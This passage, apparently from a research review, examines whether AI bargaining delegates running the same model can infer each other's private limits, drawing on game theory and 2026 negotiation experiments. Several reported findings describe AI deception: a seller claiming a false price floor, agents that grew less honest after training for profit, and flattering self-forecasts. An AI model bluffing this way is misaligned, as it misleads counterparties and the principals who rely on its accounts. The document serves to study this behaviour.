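| The model's forecast about AI agents in general after seeing those questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' forecasts about themselves after seeing those questions | 0.35 |
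| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models seem to have had a rough idea of how AI assistants behave, but to have known little about how their own behaviour differed from that of other models. Their forecasts matched their own behaviour only 0.02 better than they matched other models' behaviour. The larger models showed no detectable improvement in self-knowledge, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest one.

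The forecasts were also flattering, with models giving rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. A delegate might similarly underestimate how often it would bluff, though none of the nine evaluations involved haggling over a price. Training models on records of their behaviour improved some forecasts but also changed the behaviour, so a model could end up describing an earlier version of itself.

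Other recent results are mixed. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two small models learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers, and each predicted the other as well as it predicted itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) found that in the tests it examined, a simple linear formula applied to a numerical representation of the input did as well as the model's own report. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its own answer helped predict its behaviour more than explanations by models from other families did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), which reviews this research, concludes that models can have privileged access to their own workings for some tasks and in favourable conditions, but not reliably.

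Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, changed a model's internal activity directly rather than comparing forecasts. He added patterns that represent a concept, such as dust or secrecy, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the change and named the concept in about 20% of trials. None of the publicly released models he tested gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection.

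This is evidence of a real ability, but Lindsey calls it "highly unreliable". It also isn't the ability a delegate needs, because noticing an odd pattern in its current activity wouldn't tell a seller's delegate what it would offer as a buyer with $90.

On this evidence, a delegate should run its model to see what it does instead of asking it what it would do. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a comparison of 21 models that supports this. The models' stated judgements about text tracked the probabilities they assigned to it, but this was attributed to similarity between models in general. Binder and colleagues also point out that anyone who wants to know what a model does in a situation can put it in that situation.

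However, the simulated situation has to match the real one. Blandfort and Pawar also had each model act in new scenarios generated from a description of the original tests, and its behaviour in them had a correlation of only 0.14 with its behaviour in the originals. A seller's delegate that has to guess the buyer's instructions makes a similar approximation, so it may simulate the wrong policy even though it has the same weights as its twin.

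### When knowing about the twin changes the policy

The delegate has to judge correctly what its twin knows about its opponent. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) tested whether models behave differently when told that the other player is the same model. They used a 20-round public goods game. In each round, every player receives 10 points and chooses how many to put into a common pool. The pool grows by 60%, and the players share it equally.

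With two players, each point contributed returns 0.8 points to each player. A player therefore earns more in any round by keeping everything, but both earn more if both contribute than if neither does.

In the first study, GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. Long and Teplica told the models either that they faced another AI agent or, falsely, that they faced themselves. When both players were told to put collective welfare first, GPT-4o contributed an average of 2.3 points less per round if told it faced itself. When both were told to maximise their own payoff, it contributed 3.0 points more. Long and Teplica describe the second change as a decrease in one place, but their table and conclusions show an increase. Across all the pairings, the largest differences were about 4 points.

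These effects depended heavily on how the researchers ran the game. In the second study, they reworded the instructions, stopped reminding the models whom they faced, and stopped asking for reasons. GPT-4o's 2.3-point decrease shrank to 0.5, and its 3.0-point increase shrank to 0.1.

Only the third study used real copies, with four instances of one model in each game. When Claude Sonnet 4 with collective instructions was told it was playing against itself, it contributed up to 2.5 points more in these games but slightly less in the two-player games. Seven of the study's twelve comparisons were statistically significant.

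The models are now old and the game involved no prices, so these results can't show whether a buyer's delegate would raise or lower its offers on learning that it faced a twin. But they show that the information can change behaviour, and that the direction of the change can depend on the other instructions. If the real buyer's delegate knows that it faces a twin, a simulation that leaves this out may give the wrong probabilities. The seller's delegate should therefore include the information in its simulation, preferably in the words the buyer's delegate was given, though it may not know them.

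### A low limit or a patient instruction

Suppose a buyer's delegate faces a twin that is selling the bicycle. The seller's limit is either $30 or $60, and her instructions tell her delegate either to be patient or to sell quickly. A patient delegate asks for much more than the limit, and a hurried one asks for a little more. The table gives invented probabilities that the seller's delegate will first ask for $70.

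| Seller's limit | Patient instructions | Hurried instructions |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | 60% | 10% |
| $60 | 10% | 60% |

If all four combinations are equally likely beforehand, an ask of $70 leaves the two limits equally likely, even if the buyer's delegate knows every number in the table. If the delegate also knew that the seller's instructions were patient, it could put the chance of a $30 limit at six in seven, or 86%.

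A delegate told to be patient might assume that its twin was told the same. If the seller actually wants a quick sale, the correct figure is one in seven. The buyer's delegate might then hold out for $40 against a seller who can't go below $60, and lose a deal its principal wanted.

Further offers may help the buyer's delegate distinguish a $30 limit with patient instructions from a $60 limit with hurried ones, because a hurried delegate might concede in bigger steps or write shorter messages. If every later move were as likely under one combination as under the other, more offers would not change the odds between them, but two real policies are unlikely to match so exactly.

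A delegate could also learn what instructions principals usually give. If four in five sellers keep a patient default, the $70 ask raises the chance of a $30 limit to 71%. Inversion is therefore easier in a market where most people keep the standard instructions than in one where they write their own.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a result about a more general version of this problem. They describe a person's behaviour with a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into a policy π = p(R). An observer who sees only the policy has to infer both R and p.

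Armstrong and Mindermann's first result is that any reward function fits any policy if the observer can assume any planner. A $70 ask fits a seller with a $30 limit whose planner adds $40, one with a $60 limit whose planner adds $10, or even one with a $100 limit whose planner irrationally subtracts $30. They assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation can't reveal which reward function is correct.

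They argue that choosing the simplest explanation also fails. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as that the person wants nothing and simply follows the policy. And any sensible explanation has a counterpart of similar complexity, in which the person's wants are reversed and the planner always acts against them. For example, a skilled seller who wants a high price behaves exactly like someone who wants a low price and always does the opposite of what would achieve it.

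In terms of probability, the observer needs

P(π | R) = the sum, over all planners p, of P(π | R, p) × P(p)

and can't calculate it without P(p), the prior probability of each planner. Economists supply this missing part with an assumption, for example that bidders choose their best available bid. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) mentions research that infers bidders' preferences by assuming instead that they learn from past rounds until they have little to regret.

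Sharing a model can give a delegate part of the planner. The buyer's delegate can run its own model as a seller with a limit of $30 or $60 and observe the asking price, so it doesn't have to assume that the seller's delegate is rational. This narrows the possible planners to those that the shared model becomes under some set of instructions. The table's two columns are two such planners, and the delegate still needs a prior over them.

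### From the instructed limit to the true one

Even a delegate that knew its twin's instructions, settings and history could learn only the limit the twin was given. The twin's principal chose that limit, perhaps strategically, and running the same model doesn't help the delegate work out how.

If delegates read each other's instructed limits perfectly and settle halfway between them, the principals are in effect playing Chatterjee and Samuelson's game, with instructions in place of offers. This result is derived rather than experimental.

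If true reservation prices are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the linear equilibrium of that game tells a buyer with a reservation price of 0.70 to instruct

2/3 × 0.70 + 1/12 = 0.55

In equilibrium, a buyer who would pay up to $70 gives his delegate a limit of $55. If sellers also follow the equilibrium, he gains $10.13 on average, compared with $7.59 if he gives the delegate his true limit.

A halfway price is the Nash bargaining solution for this case, and that solution can also reward misreporting when it is used to divide other things. *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (2020), which studies how to allocate items among several people, gives an example in which one person raises her utility from 1/2 to 11/20 by misreporting what she wants.

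The seller's delegate could also try to invert the buyer's instruction. If it knew that the buyer followed the linear equilibrium, it could work back from the $55 instruction to his $70 reservation price. But that rule describes how a person or firm chooses instructions, so running the same model as the buyer's delegate doesn't reveal it. And if delegates started to set prices using the inferred reservation price, principals would have reason to choose different instructions.

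Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, studied users' incentive to mislead their own software in other games. In their model, each user gives an agent private information, such as a cost, and the agents then play a game many times. The agents minimise regret, meaning they adjust until no single fixed action would have done noticeably better on average against what the others did. The users' choice of what to tell their agents is also a game, which Kolumbus and Nisan call a meta-game. It is "manipulation-free" if every user being honest is an equilibrium.

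In one example, two firms decide how much to produce. The price is 1 minus their total output, and each firm's true cost is 1/2 per unit. If both tell their agents the truth, each produces 1/6 and earns 1/36. But if one firm tells its agent that its cost is 3/8, its agent produces more, and the other firm's agent learns to cut back. The first firm's profit rises to 1/32.

The other firm can do the same. In the equilibrium of the meta-game, both report a cost of 2/5, produce 1/5 and earn 1/50. Each firm gains by misleading its agent if the other doesn't, but both lose if both do it. The buyer and seller of the bicycle are in a similar position, except that an understated limit lowers the price the seller's delegate will accept.

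Kolumbus and Nisan describe a game in which misreporting to their agents leaves both users better off than honesty would, and a class of games in which equilibrium misreports give the same payoffs as honest reports. In a companion paper on auctions, they found that users should be honest with their agents in a first-price auction but can gain by misleading them in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid. People who bid for themselves in a second-price auction should be honest.

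Those agents don't reason about one another, whereas a language model might. But in the production example, a firm benefits from misreporting to its own agent because the report changes what the other firm's agent does. If two delegates can infer each other's limits, what one side tells its delegate also changes what the other delegate does, and the change is immediate.

Researchers have since looked for rules that remove the incentive to misreport. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (2024) mixes an ordinary truthful auction with one in which any misreport strictly lowers the bidder's payoff. For a common class of learning agents, the most a user can gain by misreporting then shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

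Bargaining delegates could remove a principal's incentive to misreport his limit by doing the shading for him. Suppose both delegates commit to trade only if the buyer's reported limit exceeds the seller's by at least $25, at a price equal to a third of the sum of the two limits plus $16.67. A buyer who reports $70 under this rule gets what he would have got by reporting $55 under the halfway rule. If $70 is his true limit and sellers are honest, he can't do better by reporting anything else. The same is true for sellers if buyers are honest.

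Principals would then instruct their delegates with their true limits, and the delegates could read them. But, as in the sealed-offer game, the delegates would sometimes have to walk away from a surplus that both could see. Principals who expected them to give in instead would misstate their limits again.

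## What experiments with language-model negotiators show

When both sides run the same model, a negotiator can gain from trying to infer the other side's reservation price only if the other side's offers depend on that price, the negotiator can work it out, and knowing it helps the negotiator bargain better. In 2026, researchers tested each of these conditions with language models, though not all with the same negotiators or the same game.

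### Whether offers depend on the limit

In one negotiation from *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.7 bargained over a loaf of bread. The seller's limit was $1.32 and the buyer's was $2.64. Neither had the other's limit, but each had the range it came from, which was $1.20 to $2.35 for sellers and $2.35 to $3.50 for buyers. The seller opened at $3.20, after making a private note to start near the top of the buyer's range. The buyer opened at $1.50 to start near the seller's likely limit.

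Both copies of Opus 4.7 based their opening offers on the other side's range. If the model always does this, a seller with a limit of $1.32 and one with a limit of $2.30 would both open at about $3.20, and the buyer couldn't tell them apart by their openings. The messages were no better as evidence. In the fourth round, the seller claimed it couldn't go below $2.30, almost a dollar above its true limit, and they traded at that price. A single negotiation can't show how common this behavior is.

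In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran a tournament of 15,000 negotiations among five frontier models, each playing both buyer and seller. They grouped the items by value and compared the share of the surplus each model captured. The stronger models adjusted their behaviour in proportion to the item's value, so their shares varied little between cheap and expensive items. Weaker models did well only on expensive items, where the gap between the buyer's and seller's reservation prices was wide enough to make up for poor bargaining.

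This shows that models adjust to the item, but not that they adjust to a private limit. Both sides could see the item's description and past prices. A buyer's delegate that always opened at half the usual price would offer $45 for a $90 bicycle and $450 for a $900 one, but it would offer $45 for the first bicycle whether the buyer's limit was $60 or $90. A seller can infer the limit from offers only if buyers with different limits make different offers for the same item.

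The tournament offers some indirect evidence that they differ. The most successful models opened aggressively and then conceded in measured steps, which Bergemann and colleagues describe as price discrimination. A seller can use falling prices to charge some buyers more than others only if buyers with high limits tend to accept sooner. A refusal would then be evidence of a low limit. Earlier acceptance would also mean that buyers with high limits didn't all wait for the price to collapse, whereas the Coase property predicts they would when offers come quickly.

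The same researchers fine-tuned two small Qwen3 models, first to imitate synthetic negotiations and then with rewards for their results against a fixed frontier opponent. The imitation stage roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but made deals rarer. The reward stage brought the deals back, though it lost some of the gain in surplus share. Imitation also reduced the differences in surplus share between cheap and expensive items, even against opponents the models hadn't met in training. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had learned to bargain in proportion to value instead of memorising prices.

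A proportional rule for making offers should be easy for a negotiator running the same model to learn, but it reveals the other side's reservation price only if the offers are proportional to that price. If a buyer's AI offers two-thirds of its reservation price, a seller who knows the rule can infer from a $60 offer that the buyer's limit is $90. If it offers two-thirds of the usual price instead, the seller learns nothing new from the offer.

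In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-235B play both sides of a car sale with ten terms, including price, delivery date and warranty. Each side had private weights for how much it cared about each term. In 123 sedan negotiations, the final price was only weakly related to the weight either side put on price, but strongly related to the first price either side proposed. These weights aren't reservation prices, and the first proposal might itself depend on them. But someone working back from the final price would mostly recover the opening price, which both sides already knew.

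Instructions can also have a much larger effect than private information. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Chen Liang and Fasheng Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer with private information about demand bargained with a seller over a quantity and a payment, and the prompts told both sides how patient each of them was. These patience figures explained 90% of the variation in surplus division that the experiment produced. The models' capability, the buyer's private type and who proposed first together explained the other 10%.

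Bargaining theory also gives patience a large role. Suppose the bicycle's buyer and seller have limits of $90 and $20, know each other's limits and take turns proposing, with the buyer first. If the buyer's discount factor is 0.9 and the seller's is 0.8, Rubinstein's formula gives the buyer

(1 − 0.8) ÷ (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 5/7

of the $70 surplus, so the price is $40. If they swap discount factors, the buyer gets 5/14 and the price is $65. An outsider who saw a price of $40, and didn't know who was more patient, couldn't tell whether the buyer was a patient one with a limit of $90 or an impatient one with a limit of about $51. In Liang and Xu's experiment both sides knew the patience figures, but a real principal could keep them in a private prompt.

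The models' offers may still have revealed the buyer's type, despite the 90% figure. If a seller with a limit of $20 always splits the surplus evenly with the buyer, the price is $40 when the buyer's limit is $60 and $55 when it is $90. Each side gets 50% of the surplus in both cases, so the buyer's limit would explain none of the variation in shares, even though the price revealed it exactly.

Liang and Xu also compared the models with a Bayesian equilibrium of the same game. The models reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations, but took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. A seller who used the equilibrium to interpret a model's offers would therefore be reasoning backward from the wrong strategy. Freyberger and Larsen's bounds on eBay users' reservation prices rest on a much weaker assumption, that nobody accepts a deal that is worse than no deal, but even this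 did not always hold for the models. The least capable ones accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations. Mid-level models did so in 0.6%, and the most capable ones never did.

Each model's bargaining style seems to be more predictable. When Liang and Xu had the same model play both sides, buyers got an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, similarly found that bargaining style varied much less between types of opponent than between models. Knowing which model the other side runs should therefore help predict its offers. But the exact version matters, because the buyer's share ranged from 53% to 91% among the Qwen models.

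### Whether models work out the other side's limit

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, TERMS-Bench, in which models bargain with a program whose policy the researchers know completely. The program has a private limit, a level of urgency between 0 and 1, and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. The model sees only the program's prices and messages. Each of 13 models played the same 1,800 negotiations of up to ten rounds.

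Much like the seller's delegate in the earlier example, the program concedes a fraction of the distance between its last price and its limit. The fraction depends on the program's urgency, its stance and the buyer's recent concessions. For a neutral seller facing a buyer who hasn't conceded recently, it is 12% when urgency is 0 and 40% when urgency is 1, and the program adds a random error. Without the error, a drop from $100 to $92 would mean a limit of about $33 at urgency 0 and $80 at urgency 1. Someone who knew all these rules could use Bayes' rule to compare the possible explanations after each new offer.

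The models didn't know the rules. In every round, the researchers asked them to estimate the program's limit, urgency and stance. For every frontier model, the combined error in these estimates stayed flat or grew over the ten rounds, even though the model had seen more evidence by the end. Most of the error came from misjudging the stance, so the combined figure is a poor measure of how well the models estimated the limit.

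More accurate beliefs didn't reliably lead to better deals. In negotiations where a deal was possible, Grok 4.20 captured 60% of the surplus with the lowest average error, while Gemini 3.1 Pro captured 64% with the highest.

Cosentino and colleagues examined agents' written reasoning and found more accurate beliefs, but they had given some of the agents a ranked list of the other side's preferences. By the middle of the talks, more than 70% of the preferences that buyers with the list attributed to the seller were correct, meaning that they were among the seller's five strongest and pointed in the right direction. Agents without the list also did better than chance. The researchers think these agents learned from the conversation, but common sense may have helped too, since any buyer can guess that the seller wants a higher price.

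### Whether knowing more raises profit

A delegate that knew its twin's policy perfectly and had the right prior could calculate an exact posterior from each offer. To measure how much this would help, Zhang and colleagues calculated the posterior themselves and gave the model a summary of it in each round. The summary included the mean estimate of the program's limit, a 90% probability range for the limit, and the probability of each stance. In another condition, they told the model the program's actual limit, urgency and stance.

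They compared the models' earnings with those of a reference policy calculated to maximize average earnings against the program. The table shows, for each kind of information, how much of the gap it closed between a model's normal earnings and the reference policy's.

| Model | Closed by the exact posterior | Closed by then revealing the truth | Gap still left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
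| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

Giving Opus 4.7 the exact posterior over the other side's reservation price closed 1% of its usual shortfall against the reference policy. Giving it the actual price added a further 130% of that shortfall, so it outperformed the reference policy, which has only the posterior to work from. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, gained little even from the actual price.

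Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing a delegate that knows its counterpart's policy. The researchers did the inversion for the model, so the result didn't depend on whether the model could predict itself, run simulations or apply Bayes' rule. Opus 4.7 still gained almost nothing from perfect inversion.

But the posterior was valuable, since the reference policy used it to earn the whole gap. The reference policy also had information that the models lacked about how the program would respond to each possible offer. A delegate facing a twin might have this information too, because it could test a demand of $80 on a copy of its own model before making it. The experiment may therefore understate the value of knowing the other side's policy.

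In other respects, inversion was easier in the experiment than it would be against a twin. The researchers knew exactly how common each limit, level of urgency and stance was, whereas a delegate would have to guess how often principals give each limit and instruction. The program also followed the same rules whether or not the model could infer its limit. A twin that expected the seller to infer its limit from its offers could change them, as the richer buyer does in the concert ticket game.

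Extra information sometimes made the models worse off. In some versions of the benchmark, the program's messages gave honest hints about its stance, and in matching versions they were neutral. All 13 models captured less of the surplus when they received the hints, by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues think the models conceded too much in response to friendly messages and coped badly with pressure.

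Cosentino and colleagues also found that informed agents often failed to benefit. They scored each agent's outcome from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (its ideal deal). When only the seller received the list of the other side's preferences, the seller's average score fell from 0.446 to 0.402, while the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719. When only the buyer received the list, its score rose by just 0.016. With DeepSeek-R1 in place of Qwen, an informed seller again did slightly worse and the buyer did better.

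The offers show that this happened because sellers tended to move towards what they thought the buyer wanted without getting anything they valued in return, although their instructions told them never to do so. When both agents had to plan a trade before each offer, with one thing to give and one to ask for, the share of negotiations between informed pairs that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals were no more efficient. The standard instructions may be partly to blame, because they also said that making a deal was important and that any deal better than walking away was worth having.

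### Sellers who did worse when they knew the buyer's limit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues came closer to the bicycle example by telling some agents the other side's actual limit. Each of five models bargained with a copy of itself over ten cheap goods, such as rice and soap. The agents played the sealed-offer game, but could exchange messages and had up to six attempts at a deal. The buyer's limit was always above the seller's, so a deal was always worthwhile. The researchers ran 80 trials per model in each of four conditions: both sides knew the other's limit, neither did, only the seller did, or only the buyer did.

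The seller's advantage is the seller's share of the surplus minus the buyer's. When only the seller was informed, the advantage for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was −0.41. The buyer got 70% of the surplus and the seller got 29%, with the rest lost in failed negotiations. When only the buyer was informed, the advantage was +0.36. The uninformed side did better with all five models, although the effect was smaller for GPT-5.5 (−0.19) and Qwen3.5-9B (−0.17) when only the seller was informed.

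When neither side was informed, Sonnet's sellers got 47% of the surplus, so knowing the buyer's limit seems to have lowered their share by about 19 percentage points, even though they could have ignored it.

Excessive honesty doesn't explain the informed agents' worse prices. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, rated their claims about their own limits at just over 1 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading without being an outright lie. Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that these claims weren't credible enough to move the price. They think the uninformed side's extreme offers worked better because an offer contains no claim for the other side to doubt, and the informed side made concessions towards those offers. Elsewhere, they blame credulous uninformed agents for making concessions, which conflicts with their own finding that the uninformed agents got better prices.

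Opening offers could produce the pattern. For rice, sellers' limits ranged from $1.20 to $2.10 and buyers' from $2.10 to $3.00. Suppose the seller's actual limit is $1.65 and the buyer's is $2.55, and each side opens with the best price it thinks the other might accept. An uninformed seller asks $3.00, while an informed one asks $2.55 because it knows the buyer won't pay more. An uninformed buyer offers $1.20, and an informed one offers $1.65. If both sides then concede at the same pace, they meet halfway between their opening offers.

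| Who knows the other's limit | Opening ask | Opening bid | Price | Seller's advantage if they meet halfway | Measured for Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | $2.55 | $1.65 | $2.10 | 0 | −0.04 |
| Only the seller | $2.55 | $1.20 | $1.88 | −0.50 | −0.41 |
| Only the buyer | $3.00 | $1.65 | $2.33 | +0.50 | +0.36 |
| Neither | $3.00 | $1.20 | $2.10 | 0 | −0.05 |

This calculation isn't from the paper, and other explanations could fit the same four numbers. If it is roughly right, knowing the other side's limit hurts the informed side by making its opening offer more realistic. If so, a delegate that has inferred the limit should make the same opening offer it would have made without it, and use the limit only to decide when to stop conceding.

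The result contradicts game theory's prediction less clearly than Miceli-Barone and colleagues say. They expected the informed side to win partly because it could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. But in their game both sides name prices simultaneously, even in the last round, so neither can make a final demand and wait for an answer. As in the single-round game, many prices can be equilibria, and knowing the other side's limit doesn't determine which one the two sides will reach. They report, however, that preliminary trials with alternating offers gave similar results.

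Claude Opus 4.7 took part in both this experiment and TERMS-Bench. In TERMS-Bench, it gained a great deal from knowing the program's limit, urgency and stance, but here, as an informed seller facing its own copy, it got only 28% of the surplus. TERMS-Bench let it make a last offer that the program had to accept or refuse. It also used its strongest reasoning setting in TERMS-Bench, while Miceli-Barone and colleagues left extended reasoning off for the Claude models to save money. Reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's reasoning models also did worse when informed. The opponents differed too. The program conceded by a formula, while Opus's copy could open with an extreme price and hold out.

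### What training for profit changed

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then used two different methods to train a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, as a buyer that knew the seller's limit, rewarding it for the share of the surplus it won. With both methods, prices fell by about 45% of the surplus. When neither side knew the other's limit, the same buyers lowered prices by only 21% and 12%. So the trained buyers bargained harder in general, and they may also have learned to use the limit.

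The trained sellers showed no such sign. They raised prices by 35% and 47% of the surplus, depending on the method, when they knew the buyer's limit, and by 48% and 49% when neither side was informed. One of the trained sellers pushed the average price slightly above the buyer's limit. The untrained buyers accepted deals that lost them money, so a seller didn't need to infer their limits to raise prices.

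Training also made the agents less honest, according to the judge, though this was not always apparent from their messages. In one negotiation over a bag of salt, two trained copies exchanged bland messages about finding a fair deal while the seller asked $7.00 from a buyer whose limit was $6.17. They traded at $6.50. Two untrained copies with the same limits and very similar messages had traded at $5.84.

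The researchers also trained one set of weights to play both roles against itself, so the two sides were true twins throughout. In most conditions, prices moved in the seller's favour rather than converging on an even split, and the twins closed fewer deals than the untrained model did with its own copy. With one training method, when only the buyer was informed, the two sides' combined gains fell from 90% of the available surplus to 83%. The same weights had learned to push much harder as a seller than as a buyer. A delegate trying to predict its twin should therefore run the model in the twin's role instead of assuming that the twin will behave as it does.

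These results come from one small model with its reasoning turned off, and the agents had no memory of earlier negotiations. A more capable model, or one that expected to meet the same opponent again, might learn something different.

### Testing copies that know they are copies

None of these experiments directly tests inversion between two delegates that know they run the same model. Miceli-Barone and colleagues used copies of the same model, but their instructions to the agents didn't mention this, and they supplied the other side's limit instead of having the agents infer it. The models in TERMS-Bench had to infer a limit, but from a program's offers. The experiments on self-prediction and similarity scores didn't involve bargaining over private limits.

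Researchers could start with records of models bargaining against copies of themselves, which include both sides' reservation prices and every offer. For each model, they could check whether opening offers rise with the reservation price when the item, the instructions and the known range of reservation prices stay the same. If they don't, another copy of the model can't use opening offers to infer the reservation price.

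If they do, researchers could next ask a seller's delegate what probability it assigns to each possible buyer's limit. If buyers' delegates follow the opening policy from the bicycle example, a seller's delegate that inferred as much as possible from the opening offer would assign the true limit an average probability of 68%, compared with 50% for one that learned nothing. Researchers could measure how close delegates get to 68% when they don't know that the buyer's delegate runs the same model, when they do know, and when they can also run copies of their own model.

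To find out whether sharing a model matters, researchers could test whether a delegate that runs a different model does just as well when it can run copies of the buyer's model. They could also change the buyer's instructions without telling the seller's delegate and measure how much of its advantage remains.

Finally, they would need to tell the buyer's delegate that the other side runs the same model and may be inferring its limit from its offers, and then check whether delegates with limits of $90 and $60 still make different opening offers.
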